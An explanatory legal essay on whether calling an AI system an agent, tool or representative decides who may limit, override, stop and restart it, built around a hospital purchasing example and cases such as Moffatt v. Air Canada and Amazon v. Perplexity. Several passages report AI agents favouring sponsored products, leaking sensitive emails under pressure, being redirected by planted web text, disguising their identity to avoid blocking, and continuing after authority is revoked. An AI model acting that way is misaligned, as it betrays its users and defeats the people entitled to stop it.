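# Do legal labels such as agent, tool or representative settle who may oversee and shut down an AI system?

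## What do the labels mean, and what are oversight rights?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through several steps and acts on other systems with limited human direction. The term describes how the software works and gives it no legal status. Where a chatbot might suggest a flight, an AI agent can book it, pay for it and rebook when the airline cancels. Because such software spends money and sends messages on someone's behalf, people need to know who has the authority to limit it, inspect it and switch it off. Lawyers, courts and developers often start by asking whether the system is an agent, a tool, a representative of the firm that runs it, or perhaps a legal person. Each label brings different rules about who is in charge.

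These labels have already come up in legal disputes, and in one case a single argument treated the same chatbot as an agent, a representative and something close to a legal person. Desai and Riedl (2025) describe the case in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline then refused to honour it. When the customer took the dispute to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal read this as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and rejected the defence.

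### A hospital's purchasing system

Suppose a hospital buys its supplies through an AI agent. One company built the underlying model, and a software vendor built the purchasing system on top of it and put the system into service. The system holds the hospital's login credentials and may spend up to 50,000 euros on an order. One day it starts ordering from a supplier the hospital has not approved.

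The company that built the model is the developer. The vendor is the deployer because it put a system based on the model into service. The hospital is the user because it gives the system its tasks. (The EU's AI Act defines "deployer" as whoever uses a system under their own authority, so the hospital would be the deployer under the Act.) The supplier and the patients who will need the goods are third parties.

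### Three senses of "agent"

Lord Herschell, a British judge, complained in 1897 that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused" than "agent". Kolt (2025) repeats the complaint in *Governing AI Agents*, with good reason, since computer scientists, economists and lawyers now use the word to mean different things.

In computing, an agent is "just something that acts", a definition Kolt takes from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They also expect a computer agent to run autonomously, perceive its surroundings, persist over time, adapt to change and pursue goals. The field probably borrowed the term from physics and biology, according to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), which also describes a formal vocabulary from 1993 that sorted agents by whether they were successful, capable, perceptive, reactive or reflexive.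 These definitions don't mention anyone on whose behalf the agent acts. Programmers usually build agents to act for someone, as Desai and Riedl point out, but the relationship rests on a specification, and the software does not consent to it. One definition from 1996 describes the agent as acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", which a lawyer would consider disloyal. By 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings were warning that "agent" might become a "noise term".

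In economics, an agent is someone whom one or more people, the principals, engage to perform a service for them, delegating some decisions along with it. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave this classic definition in 1976. Economists study the losses when the agent's behaviour drifts from the principal's goals, and the expense of watching for drift. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, notes that the definition covers many relationships in which one person's conduct affects another's interests without any power to act for them in law. For example, economists treat company directors as agents of the shareholders, although American agency law does not.

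In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control, and who can change the principal's legal position. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), the standard summary of American judge-made law on the subject, defines agency by the same elements of consent, action on another's behalf and control. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a plainer model instruction for jurors in the western United States, requires that the principal control, or have the right to control, how the agent performs the work. The computing and economic definitions of an agent don't include the power to change the principal's legal position. For example, a contract that a legal agent signs within their authority binds the principal.

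*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that the technical and legal ideas of an agent partly match. Computer scientists and lawyers have both worked hard on how to get an agent to do what someone wants when the instructions are incomplete. Computer scientists have said much less about loyalty, or about the outsiders who deal with the agent.

The sentence "The hospital's agent placed the order" has different meanings in computing, economics and law. A programmer would mean that a piece of software acted. An economist would mean that the hospital delegated a decision and should worry about how well it turned out. A lawyer would mean that a person with authority committed the hospital to pay, and that the hospital was entitled to tell that person not to. The sentence can be true in the computing sense but false in the legal one, so a listener who accepts it in the first sense may wrongly draw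 legal conclusions from it. Scholars can also confuse these senses. Desai and Riedl quote a call to "take seriously the word agent in its legal and social sense", and reply that equating a software agent with a human one is a mistake. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, uses a capital A for the legal role and a small one for the software.

### Tool, representative and legal person

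A tool is a thing through which a person acts, so that its acts count in law as that person's. A rule of attribution decides whose act, knowledge or fault a system's conduct counts as. In a 2006 comment that Kolt quotes, the American Law Institute treated software as a tool, calling programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though only "at present". Kolt writes that AI agents are "not mere tools, but actors", but he is describing how the software works. With an image generator, a human picks the model and sets a narrow task, whereas with an AI agent, the human supplies a goal and the software works out the steps. The Institute's comment concerns attribution, so a system could be an actor in Kolt's sense and still be a tool in law. In *AI Agents: Tools or … Actors?* (2025), a review of Kolt's article for the online journal Jotwell, Eliza Mik questions him on where the line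 between tools and actors falls and whether autonomy is a matter of degree.

A representative speaks or decides for someone else, but does not always take instructions from them. A sales representative must follow the firm's instructions, while the guardian of a small child must use their own judgement, because the child is too young to give instructions. A legal agent is like the sales representative. In DeMott's account, the agent extends the principal (the person the agent acts for) and does not replace them. She discusses *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, a 2013 case in which the sponsors of a ballot measure that California's voters had approved wanted to defend it in court after the state's officials declined to. The US Supreme Court held that the sponsors were not agents of the state, because they owed it no duty of loyalty and it did not control them.

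A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Both human beings and companies are legal persons, so the status does not indicate whether an entity is conscious or has moral worth. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that AI systems are not legal persons. Whether legislators should ever grant them that status is a separate debate. A legal agent must be a legal person because it has to be able to consent and owe duties, whereas a tool is a thing and has no duties.

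These definitions rely on the common law, the judge-made tradition of England, the United States and countries with related legal systems. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, criticises scholars for leaving out civil-law systems, which are based mainly on legal codes. A hospital that pays in euros is probably in a civil-law country.

### The five parts of oversight rights

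Oversight rights are the legal rights and powers to set a system's permissions, see what it does, override it, stop it and decide whether it may resume. At least in practice, several parties share control of an AI agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists them: a trainer shapes the model, a host writes its standing instructions, a developer adds prompts and tools, and a user types in the task. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* reports a proposal to identify the principal by level of involvement, supervisory power and ability to control the system directly. For the hospital's system, those tests might well identify different organisations.

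A permission is what a system is allowed to do, not what it is technically able to do. The 50,000-euro limit is a permission, whereas a working password gives the system an ability. The hospital might set permissions as user, the vendor might restrict which functions its customers can switch on, and the developer might forbid certain uses of its model. Legislators can also ban a use. Third parties can limit an AI agent too. Desai and Riedl stress that an agent cannot complete a purchase unless the seller's systems allow it. Permissions can also change. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, needed its user's consent for certain actions, and Kolt reports that its developers planned to relax that requirement over time.

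Access to information covers the record of what the system did, the instructions it was running under and what its makers know about its faults. The hospital has an interest in all this information but may hold little of it. Kolt compares the hospital to an employer who knows less than the job candidate before hiring and cannot easily check the work afterwards. The vendor will usually have the logs, and the developer will usually have the test results. A supplier may want to know who is responsible for an order before shipping it, and a regulator may want all of the information.

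Overriding a system means replacing or reversing one of its decisions while it keeps running. The hospital might cancel the order with the new supplier and let the others through. If that order has already become a contract, though, cancelling it in the hospital's software does not release the hospital from it, and the supplier may have to agree. Deployers and developers also override users, usually in advance. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that developers' prompts take precedence over users' prompts for safety and security. A court could also set a transaction aside.

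Stopping power is the legal authority to halt a system, as distinct from the technical ability to halt it. The hospital can change its passwords, the vendor can shut down the service and the developer can cut off access to the model, so each has the ability to stop the purchasing but may not have the authority. The state might act through a regulator's order, and an affected supplier or patient might ask a court for an injunction. Ability and authority can both be missing. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, worried in 1960 about machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor whom Kolt quotes, worries about AI agents for which nobody has worked out "how and under what authority to turn them off", and compares them to space junk.

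The right to decide when a stopped system restarts is easy to overlook. On many production lines, any worker may press the emergency stop, but someone else decides when the line restarts. The hospital could likewise let any member of its purchasing staff stop the system but allow only a manager to restart it. The vendor or developer might insist on a repair first, a regulator might require its own approval, and a third party might win a court order that keeps the system off until the parties settle a dispute. Control over the restart matters to whoever stopped the system, because if the vendor may switch it back on the next morning without asking, the hospital has stopped it only overnight.

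### Claims, powers and "shutdown rights"

The phrase "a right to shut the system down" is ambiguous. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld argued that lawyers use the word "right" for several different legal relations, and distinguished these relations from one another. The two that matter most here are claims and powers. A has a claim against B when B owes A a duty. If the vendor has promised the hospital monthly logs, for example, the hospital has a claim to them. A has a power when A can change somebody's legal position by A's own act, as a person does by rewriting a will.

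One way to tell a claim from a power is to ask what happens if the other side refuses. If the vendor withholds logs that the hospital has a claim to, it breaches its duty, but the hospital still has no logs until the vendor relents or a court makes it hand them over. If the hospital has the power to withdraw the system's permission to buy and uses it, the permission ends even if the vendor objects, and any later order is unauthorised. The software may keep ordering anyway, so technical ability matters too. A right to shut down is therefore mostly a power, though it usually comes with some claims, such as a claim that the vendor carry out the shutdown when told to. Rights to set permissions, override the system and decide whether it resumes are also mostly powers, while a right to information is mostly a claim.

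Someone can have the power to do something and still commit a wrong by doing it. In DeMott's example from agency law, a principal can end an agent's authority even when doing so breaks their contract, though the principal may then owe damages.

So "shutdown rights" covers two questions: who has the power to stop the system, and whether anyone has a claim against its being stopped. The vendor might have such a claim if the hospital has signed up for a fixed term, and so might a patient whose treatment depends on the next delivery. The system itself could have one only if it could hold claims at all, which is a question of legal personhood. Answering one of the two questions doesn't answer the other. The hospital might have full power to stop the system but owe the vendor compensation for using that power, or nobody might have a claim against a shutdown that no one present has the authority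 to order.

### The classification view and the functional view

On the classification view, a system's legal category should settle the oversight rights over it. Someone who holds this view would ask whether the purchasing system is the hospital's legal agent, its tool or something else, and then check the rules for that category to see who may stop it. Mik states this assumption in a review of Kolt, writing that crossing the line from tool to actor "is supposed to trigger a different legal regime". The relevant category is the one a court or legislature would assign, even if the seller describes the system differently. Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, calls agency "the label the law applies to a relationship" of a certain kind. DeMott adds that the parties' own name for their relationship does not decide its legal category, though the way they describe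 its workings can be relevant.

On the functional view, the purposes of oversight should determine who has oversight rights, whatever people call the system. Someone who holds this view would ask who stands to lose from the orders to the new supplier, who is in a position to notice them, and who could halt them in time. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) supplies a premise for this view: AI agents that take consequential actions will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, "irrespective of their legal classification". Under the functional view, legal categories can still matter for other questions, such as who pays for a mistake.

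The two views may well both imply that the hospital can stop its purchasing system today. They differ if a legislature reclassifies the system but leaves everything else the same, including the model, the credentials, the spending limit and the unapproved supplier. On the classification view, the question of who may stop the system is then open again, while on the functional view the answer stays the same unless the new status gives somebody an interest that oversight ought to protect.

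## If an AI system is called an agent, what control follows?

If a court accepts that the purchasing system is the hospital's legal agent, the hospital is its principal, and American agency law gives principals a good deal of control. They decide what the agent may do, the agent must follow their instructions, and they can end its authority at any time. The rules below come from the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, which is not a statute but is widely relied on by courts and legislatures. A court in the hospital's own country might apply different rules, but the *Restatement* shows in detail how a developed law of agency divides control.

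### Agreement and the right of control

Section 1.01 requires both sides to agree that the agent will work under the principal's control. The hospital agrees by switching the system on and handing over its login details. The software cannot agree, because it is not a legal person, but the vendor can. A contract in which the vendor promises to run the hospital's purchasing on the hospital's instructions might well make the vendor the hospital's agent.

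Paying for a service does not make someone a principal. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott describes *Batzel v. Smith*, a 2003 case about a website that published an email accusing a woman of owning paintings looted in the Second World War. She sued the website's operator and its commercial sponsor. The sponsor had given the operator $8,000, but their agreement gave the sponsor no right to control what the operator published, and all the judges agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's conduct. By the same reasoning, if the hospital's contract lets the vendor choose suppliers freely, the hospital looks more like a customer than a principal, however much it pays.

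This is awkward for the classification view, because a court decides whether the hospital has the right to direct the work before it calls the relationship agency. Anyone who argues that the hospital may control the system because the system is its agent has therefore assumed part of the conclusion. The label still adds to the control the parties started with. Once an agency exists, the law attaches a duty of obedience and a power of revocation, even if the contract mentions neither. The contract usually cannot remove the power of revocation.

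### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law calls an agent's permissions "actual authority." Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the action taken. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, extends this to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. The casebook includes a question about what an instruction to fix some brakes would cover. The instruction presumably covers ordering the parts but not opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

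An order for 60,000 euros is plainly outside the system's authority because it exceeds the hospital's spending limit. The order from an unapproved supplier is harder to judge. If the hospital told the system to buy only from listed suppliers, the order was unauthorised. But if the hospital only asked it to keep surgical gloves in stock, and every approved supplier had run out, a human buyer might reasonably have thought the hospital wanted them to look elsewhere.

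When the buyer is software, a court needs a substitute for the buyer's reasonable belief. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz suggests looking at the user's commands and settings, and adds that a court might infer authority where a user has repeatedly let the system do a kind of task without intervening. A hospital that watched several odd orders go through and did nothing may have widened the system's authority. Keeping the goods can have the same effect, because under the doctrine of ratification, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it.

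A human agent who exceeds their authority also has to pay for it. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of an agent whose principal allows $100 for an overnight delivery. If the agent spends $150 without authority for the extra, the agent owes the principal $50. Software has no money, so the hospital would have to seek repayment from the vendor, and its chances of getting it would depend largely on the contract.

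Outsiders often can't see these limits, and the doctrine of apparent authority protects them. Under section 2.03, the principal is responsible to a third party who reasonably believes that the actor has authority, if that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. DeMott uses *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006) to show where this protection ends. A man used an email address with Recovery Express's domain name to buy railcars for scrap, and his cheque for about $116,000 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, where the man held no position. The court ruled that the email address alone didn't give the seller good reason to think he could commit the company to the deal.

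In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a recording company sent an agent to hire singers for recitals that would show how accurate its recordings were. The company had privately told the agent to make the singers' pay depend on each recital's revenue, but the agent hired them on the usual unconditional terms. The court held the company to those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect the restriction.

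If a supplier has only the hospital's email domain to go on, the order resembles the railcar case. If the hospital has told its suppliers that the system now handles purchasing, a 60,000-euro order looks more like the singers' case, and the supplier can probably make the hospital pay. A spending limit known only to the hospital and the vendor does little to protect the hospital from outsiders' claims.

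### Instructions and revocation

Section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within its actual authority and to follow all lawful instructions from the principal or from people the principal designates. The hospital could designate its chief pharmacist, who could then redirect an order without asking the board. In Hohfeld's terms, the hospital has a claim to obedience. It also has a claim to information, because section 8.11 requires an agent to pass on facts that matter to the work.

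The word "lawful" limits what the hospital can demand. For example, the hospital cannot oblige an agent to buy stolen medicines. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors to build a similar limit into AI agents for high-stakes settings. These agents would refuse illegal acts even when those acts would help their principals.

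The principal's strongest right, in section 3.10, is to revoke the agent's actual authority by telling the agent so, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. The hospital could therefore revoke it without a reason, even during a fixed term, though it might owe damages. The hospital also controls the restart, because actual authority comes from the principal's expression of assent and only the principal can grant it again.

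A revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. A phone call is enough to notify a human buyer. If the software itself were the agent, a court would have to decide what counts as notice. It might be a message to the vendor's help desk, a changed setting, or an instruction that the model has processed. If the vendor's staff read the hospital's email on Friday but didn't change the settings until Monday, the court's choice would determine whether the weekend's orders were authorized. The problem is much smaller if the vendor is the agent, because then only notice to the vendor matters.

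Authority can also lapse without anyone revoking it. Under section 3.09, it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If a newspaper reports that the new supplier's gloves are contaminated, a human buyer should stop ordering them without waiting to be told. The rule depends on the agent noticing such things. A purchasing system that nobody has connected to safety notices could keep ordering long after its authority has ended.

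Section 3.10 also lets an agent renounce its authority on the same terms as the principal can revoke it. If the vendor is the agent, it can stop acting for the hospital even if doing so breaches its contract. A hospital that depends on the system for insulin might find this more worrying than a few unwanted orders.

Ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which continues under section 3.11 for as long as outsiders can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. Suppose the hospital revokes the system's authority on Friday, but a copy is still running on Saturday and places an order with a supplier that has dealt with it for years. If the supplier has heard nothing, the hospital probably has to pay. The 2010 edition of the California Civil Code protected anyone who dealt with an agent in good faith and without actual knowledge of the revocation.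 That wording could favour a supplier who had overlooked a public announcement, whereas under the *Restatement* the supplier's belief would still have to be reasonable. Under either rule, the hospital should write to its suppliers as well as to the vendor.

### Powers that the principal cannot revoke

A principal cannot always revoke a power that looks like an agent's authority. Suppose a bank lends the hospital money to buy a stock of medicines, and the hospital gives the bank the power to sell it in the hospital's name if the hospital misses a repayment. Sections 3.12 and 3.13 call this a power given as security. The bank holds the power to protect its own loan, so the hospital cannot revoke it unless the two have agreed otherwise. The power ends when the hospital repays the loan, when using the power becomes illegal or impossible, or when the bank gives it up. If the bank holds the power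 for another lender's benefit, it needs that lender's consent to give it up.

The same sections cover irrevocable proxies, which let one person vote another's shares. If the hospital owns shares in a joint purchasing company, it could give another shareholder an irrevocable right to vote them, provided the arrangement complies with the relevant legislation.

Now suppose the bank uses an AI system to sell the medicines. The hospital can tell the bank to switch it off, but the bank would keep its power to sell. The vendor of the purchasing system could not get the same protection just by writing "irrevocable" into its contract. An irrevocable power has to protect someone's title to property or secure a duty that exists apart from the agency relationship, and the vendor's interest in earning its fees would not normally qualify.

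Whether the hospital can revoke a power therefore depends on whose interest the power protects, not on what its holder is called. California's code used "agent" both for someone whose power the principal could revoke and for someone whose power was "coupled with an interest" and survived revocation. This roughly fits the functional view. A defender of the classification view could reply that the law has only drawn a finer category, and that judges still decide cases by asking whether a power belongs in it. That is true, but to answer, judges have to look at what the power is for.

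### Two rules that cut against the label

Under Section 1.02, what the parties call their relationship does not decide whether it is an agency, and neither does industry or popular usage. If the vendor markets its software as a "procurement agent", a court will still ask whether the hospital has the right of control. Likewise, a vendor that does everything an agent does is still an agent, even if a clause in the contract denies it.

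The official comment to section 1.04 goes further and treats programs as their users' instruments "at present". DeMott, the *Restatement*'s Reporter (its principal drafter), bases this on programs' lack of legal personhood and compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Intelligence is not the test, since a child with fairly modest abilities can act as an agent and commit an adult to a contract that the child could not make alone. Kleinberger also excludes machines and programs from being agents, even when they act as intermediaries.

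The exclusion helps people whom the software harms. An employer can escape liability for a worker who goes on a "frolic", the legal term for an errand of the worker's own. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is not like that worker, even if it fails in a way that nobody anticipated. If courts began to treat the purchasing system as an agent, the hospital might gain an excuse that it doesn't have now. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, similarly objects that agency stops being useful where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble, because principals are not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority.

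Other scholars think the comment is out of date. Powell argues in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that it deals with automated programs, which work in structured settings, but not with autonomous systems that can respond to events their makers did not foresee. Powell wants the law to recognise such systems as persons for the purposes of agency. Kolt cites Matthew Scherer in support of a similar conclusion, since agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to disobey. For the opposing view, he cites Anthony Bellia, who thinks the relationship between a user and a bot would be "unrecognizable" as agency.

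Powell and Scherer show that a purchasing system can raise the problems agency law was made for, but their case for applying its remedies is weaker. A system that chooses its own means may still have no assets to compensate the hospital when it disobeys.

One way around this is to apply agency law to the company behind the software. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) reads the comment to mean that the provider, not the code, holds the delegated authority and can exceed it. Wu is writing about access to websites, after Amazon tried to keep Perplexity's shopping assistant out of its store, and proposes asking on whose behalf the software was acting. If the vendor used the hospital's login to steer orders to a supplier that paid the vendor a commission, the vendor would be acting for itself rather than for the hospital. On this reading, the hospital would have a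 company it could instruct, dismiss and sue.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, whom many of those employers had rejected, sued Workday for discrimination. US federal discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and in July 2024 a federal court in California let his claims proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent.

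The court looked at the functions that customers had delegated to Workday. Mobley alleged that Workday's product rejected some applicants and moved others forward, which an employer's own staff have traditionally done. A company that takes over such work can be an agent under the statutes, whatever it calls its product.

The alleged agent is Workday, not its software, but accounts of the case can confuse the two. Frankfurt Kurnit first writes that Workday could be liable as an "agent", and then that the court thought Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent. Only the first description fits the lawsuit. Unlike its software, Workday can appear in court, pay damages and change the product.

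In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated, and neither finally decided whether it was an agent. Frankfurt Kurnit's 2026 account reports no judgment on the merits.

*Mobley* gives the functional view some support, because the court reasoned from the work employers had handed over. But the court was deciding who might be liable, not whether an employer could switch the screening off or whether an applicant could demand that a person review a rejection.

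### Can agency law still help?

Even if the vendor is the agent, other companies may also shape what the system does. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas several actors, from the model's trainer to the user, control an AI agent. In their view, none of the companies involved fits the role of agent on its own, and the user has no contract with most of them. The user also can't see or change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its standing instructions or its safety filters. An AI provider shapes how the system reasons, whereas a human agent's employer gives instructions from outside.

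Cheong and colleagues also point to evidence of divided loyalty. In one test of 23 language models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another study, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent. Such hidden influence could explain the hospital's unapproved supplier. The vendor's instructions might favour a business partner, or text on the supplier's website might have redirected the system. Christina Lee, whose work the Regulatory Review summarises, calls the developers who hold such concealed influence "shadow principals". She argues that existing agency law gives courts no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them.

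Agency law can accommodate several companies. Under the *Restatement*, several principals can appoint one agent together, and an agent with the right authority can appoint subagents, for whose conduct it is responsible to the principal. Cheong and colleagues accept that human agency often involves intermediaries, with the law treating each link as a separate principal-agent relationship. The hospital could be the vendor's principal, and the vendor could be responsible for a company that hosts the model. The objection is stronger on evidence, because the hospital needs to know which company caused the order to use its rights against the right one, and it probably can't find that out by itself.

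Kolt uses agency law to analyze AI agents, without arguing that they are legal agents, and thinks that it identifies the right problems. The agent knows more than the principal, has discretion, may be disloyal and may delegate its work to others. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt argues that each might fail with AI agents. A bonus may not change how software pursues a goal. The hospital's staff can't check every order if the system places them very fast and for reasons that are hard to follow. And it isn't clear how a fine or a damaged reputation would change an AI agent's conduct.

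These are arguments about how the technology works, not experimental results, and Kolt makes them cautiously. They apply much less to the vendor, which does respond to money and lawsuits. In place of the old remedies, Kolt wants more visibility into how AI agents operate, clearer liability for the companies that build and use them, and agents that serve society's interests as well as their users'. The last proposal departs from ordinary agency law. If the hospital told its buyer to purchase every mask in the region, a loyal buyer would do it as long as it was legal, while the kind of agent Kolt wants might have to consider the other hospitals.

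Desai and Riedl would leave the legal rules for human agents unchanged and treat agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid", which engineers would then build systems to meet. They rely partly on the application programming interface (API), the fixed channel through which a seller's systems accept or refuse another program's requests. They also rely on value alignment, training a model to behave in line with human values, and want developers to include loyalty among those values. Finally, they want systems to explain mistakes after making them and to explain plans before acting, so that a user can catch a bad plan in time.

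This approach would give the hospital some protection that doesn't depend on a court. The system might explain in advance that it was about to use a new supplier because the usual one was out of stock, and a member of staff could say no. APIs would protect the hospital less reliably, because the new supplier's API would normally accept any properly completed order from a hospital. The hospital or the vendor would have to put the list of approved suppliers into the purchasing system. That system could enforce the list, but somebody would still need the authority to decide what goes on it.

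*A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a post by the policy writer Dean Ball in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes adapting agency law. Ball wrote it just after the US Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in the *NetChoice* cases, in which several justices wondered whether an AI's decisions count as the speech of its owners. He thinks nobody can design a complete set of rules for AI agents in advance, and would let judges or arbitrators develop the law one dispute at a time.

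Ball's "tool-based agency law framework" would make users responsible for what their AI models do, including crimes committed on their behalf, unless a model wildly exceeds the scope of its "employment". The user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the user's own prompts would define that scope. Ball calls the proposal speculative. Its exception departs from DeMott's account, which gives a program's user no such "frolic" defence. Ball's hospital might have one, and somebody else, perhaps the developer, would then bear the loss. That seems fair if the developer could have prevented the failure, but an unpaid supplier would have to work out whom to sue.

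Ball's method is also better suited to deciding who should pay for the unwanted gloves than to deciding whether the night shift may stop the next order. Courts can take their time over payment, but the night shift can't wait for them to decide a series of cases before it acts.

### Outsiders, the state and stops that fail

Agency law lets the principal revoke the agent's authority and lets the agent renounce it. The supplier in the hospital example can refuse an order, but it cannot end the system's authority. A health regulator can't instruct the agent, and neither can a patient who will run out of medicine because of a bad order. Under section 3.06 of the *Restatement*, an agent's actual authority can end in circumstances that a statute specifies. But the power to stop the agent then comes from the statute, and a legislature could write the same rule for software that is nobody's agent.

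Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in 2026, would do something similar for users. The Regulatory Review reports that it would require consumer-facing AI agents to work under documented, limited and revocable authorisation from the user, and to keep records of what they do. Consumers would gain several of a principal's rights without a court having to decide whether the software is a legal agent. The bill concerns consumer products, so it probably wouldn't apply to the hospital's system.

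An agent may keep going even when its principal has every right in the *Restatement*. The *Restatement* acknowledges this in a comment, quoted by Kolt, which says that a principal's power to control how an agent uses its authority "will seldom be perfect". The law discourages human agents from disobeying by making them liable. For example, a buyer who keeps placing orders after a hospital has revoked their authority risks having to pay for the goods. Liability doesn't deter software, so somebody has to cancel its logins, stored payment details and scheduled orders one by one.

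The hospital may need the vendor's help to do that, and the word "agent" could matter in practice here. If the vendor is the hospital's agent, section 8.09 obliges it to follow a lawful instruction to shut down the purchasing it runs for the hospital. If the vendor only supplies software, the hospital must rely mainly on whatever help the contract promises.

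## If it is called a tool, who may limit it and stop it?

If the vendor only supplies software, a court may well treat the purchasing system as the hospital's tool. An order for gloves from an unapproved supplier would then be the hospital's own order, as if a buyer had typed it in. The hospital can tighten the settings or switch the software off for any reason or none. It doesn't need the software's consent or have to give it notice, and the software can't have a claim against being stopped.

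If the system is called a tool, the hospital also can't argue that an agent exceeded its authority, because a tool has no authority. If the system orders gloves worth 60,000 euros, the hospital has to rely on arguments open to anyone who makes a contract by mistake, for example that the supplier knew the order was an error.

### Whose act is it?

American contract law took this approach long before anyone sold AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" in section 2 as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or read the terms.

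The word "agent" is only a name here. In their official comment, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool of the person who employs it, and as a general rule they hold that person responsible for the results. They also expected the technology to change, and said courts could interpret the definition accordingly if programs one day learned to "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They arguably had in mind programs like a purchasing system that picks its own suppliers, but they did not suggest that its user would be any less responsible.

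UETA helps a court decide who made a contract but offers little help in undoing one. Section 10 protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 11 instead of 1 in an online shop. If the program gave no chance to correct the error, the shopper can cancel the order by acting promptly and not keeping the benefit. Section 10 doesn't give this right to a business whose own software made the mistake.

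In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without any statute about software. The airline's chatbot had said that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but another page of the website gave the correct policy. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault. The case was easy in one respect, because the airline was the only defendant and so the tribunal didn't have to decide whose chatbot it was.

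California has since barred the airline's kind of defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. This rule doesn't depend on calling AI a tool. If the hospital were in California, the developer, the vendor and the hospital would all lose this defence, and a court would still have to divide the blame among them.

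### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on AI agents as tools concerns a shopping assistant. Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

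Amazon objected to Perplexity's Comet operating on its site. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet worked inside customers' logged-in accounts without identifying itself. Its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Much of the dispute concerned the "user-agent string", a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that a string identifying the Comet Assistant would have let Amazon block it.

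In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law that allows civil suits as well as prosecutions, and under California's equivalent. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to protect advertising. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, it said AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements.

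On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", Search Engine Journal reports. The order barred Perplexity's AI agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a rival social network kept entering Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook had withdrawn permission. Perplexity appealed, and court stays kept the injunction from ever taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

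At the appeal hearing in June, the judges looked for a fitting comparison. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Another member of the panel, John Hinderaker, wondered whether an AI agent ever has intent.

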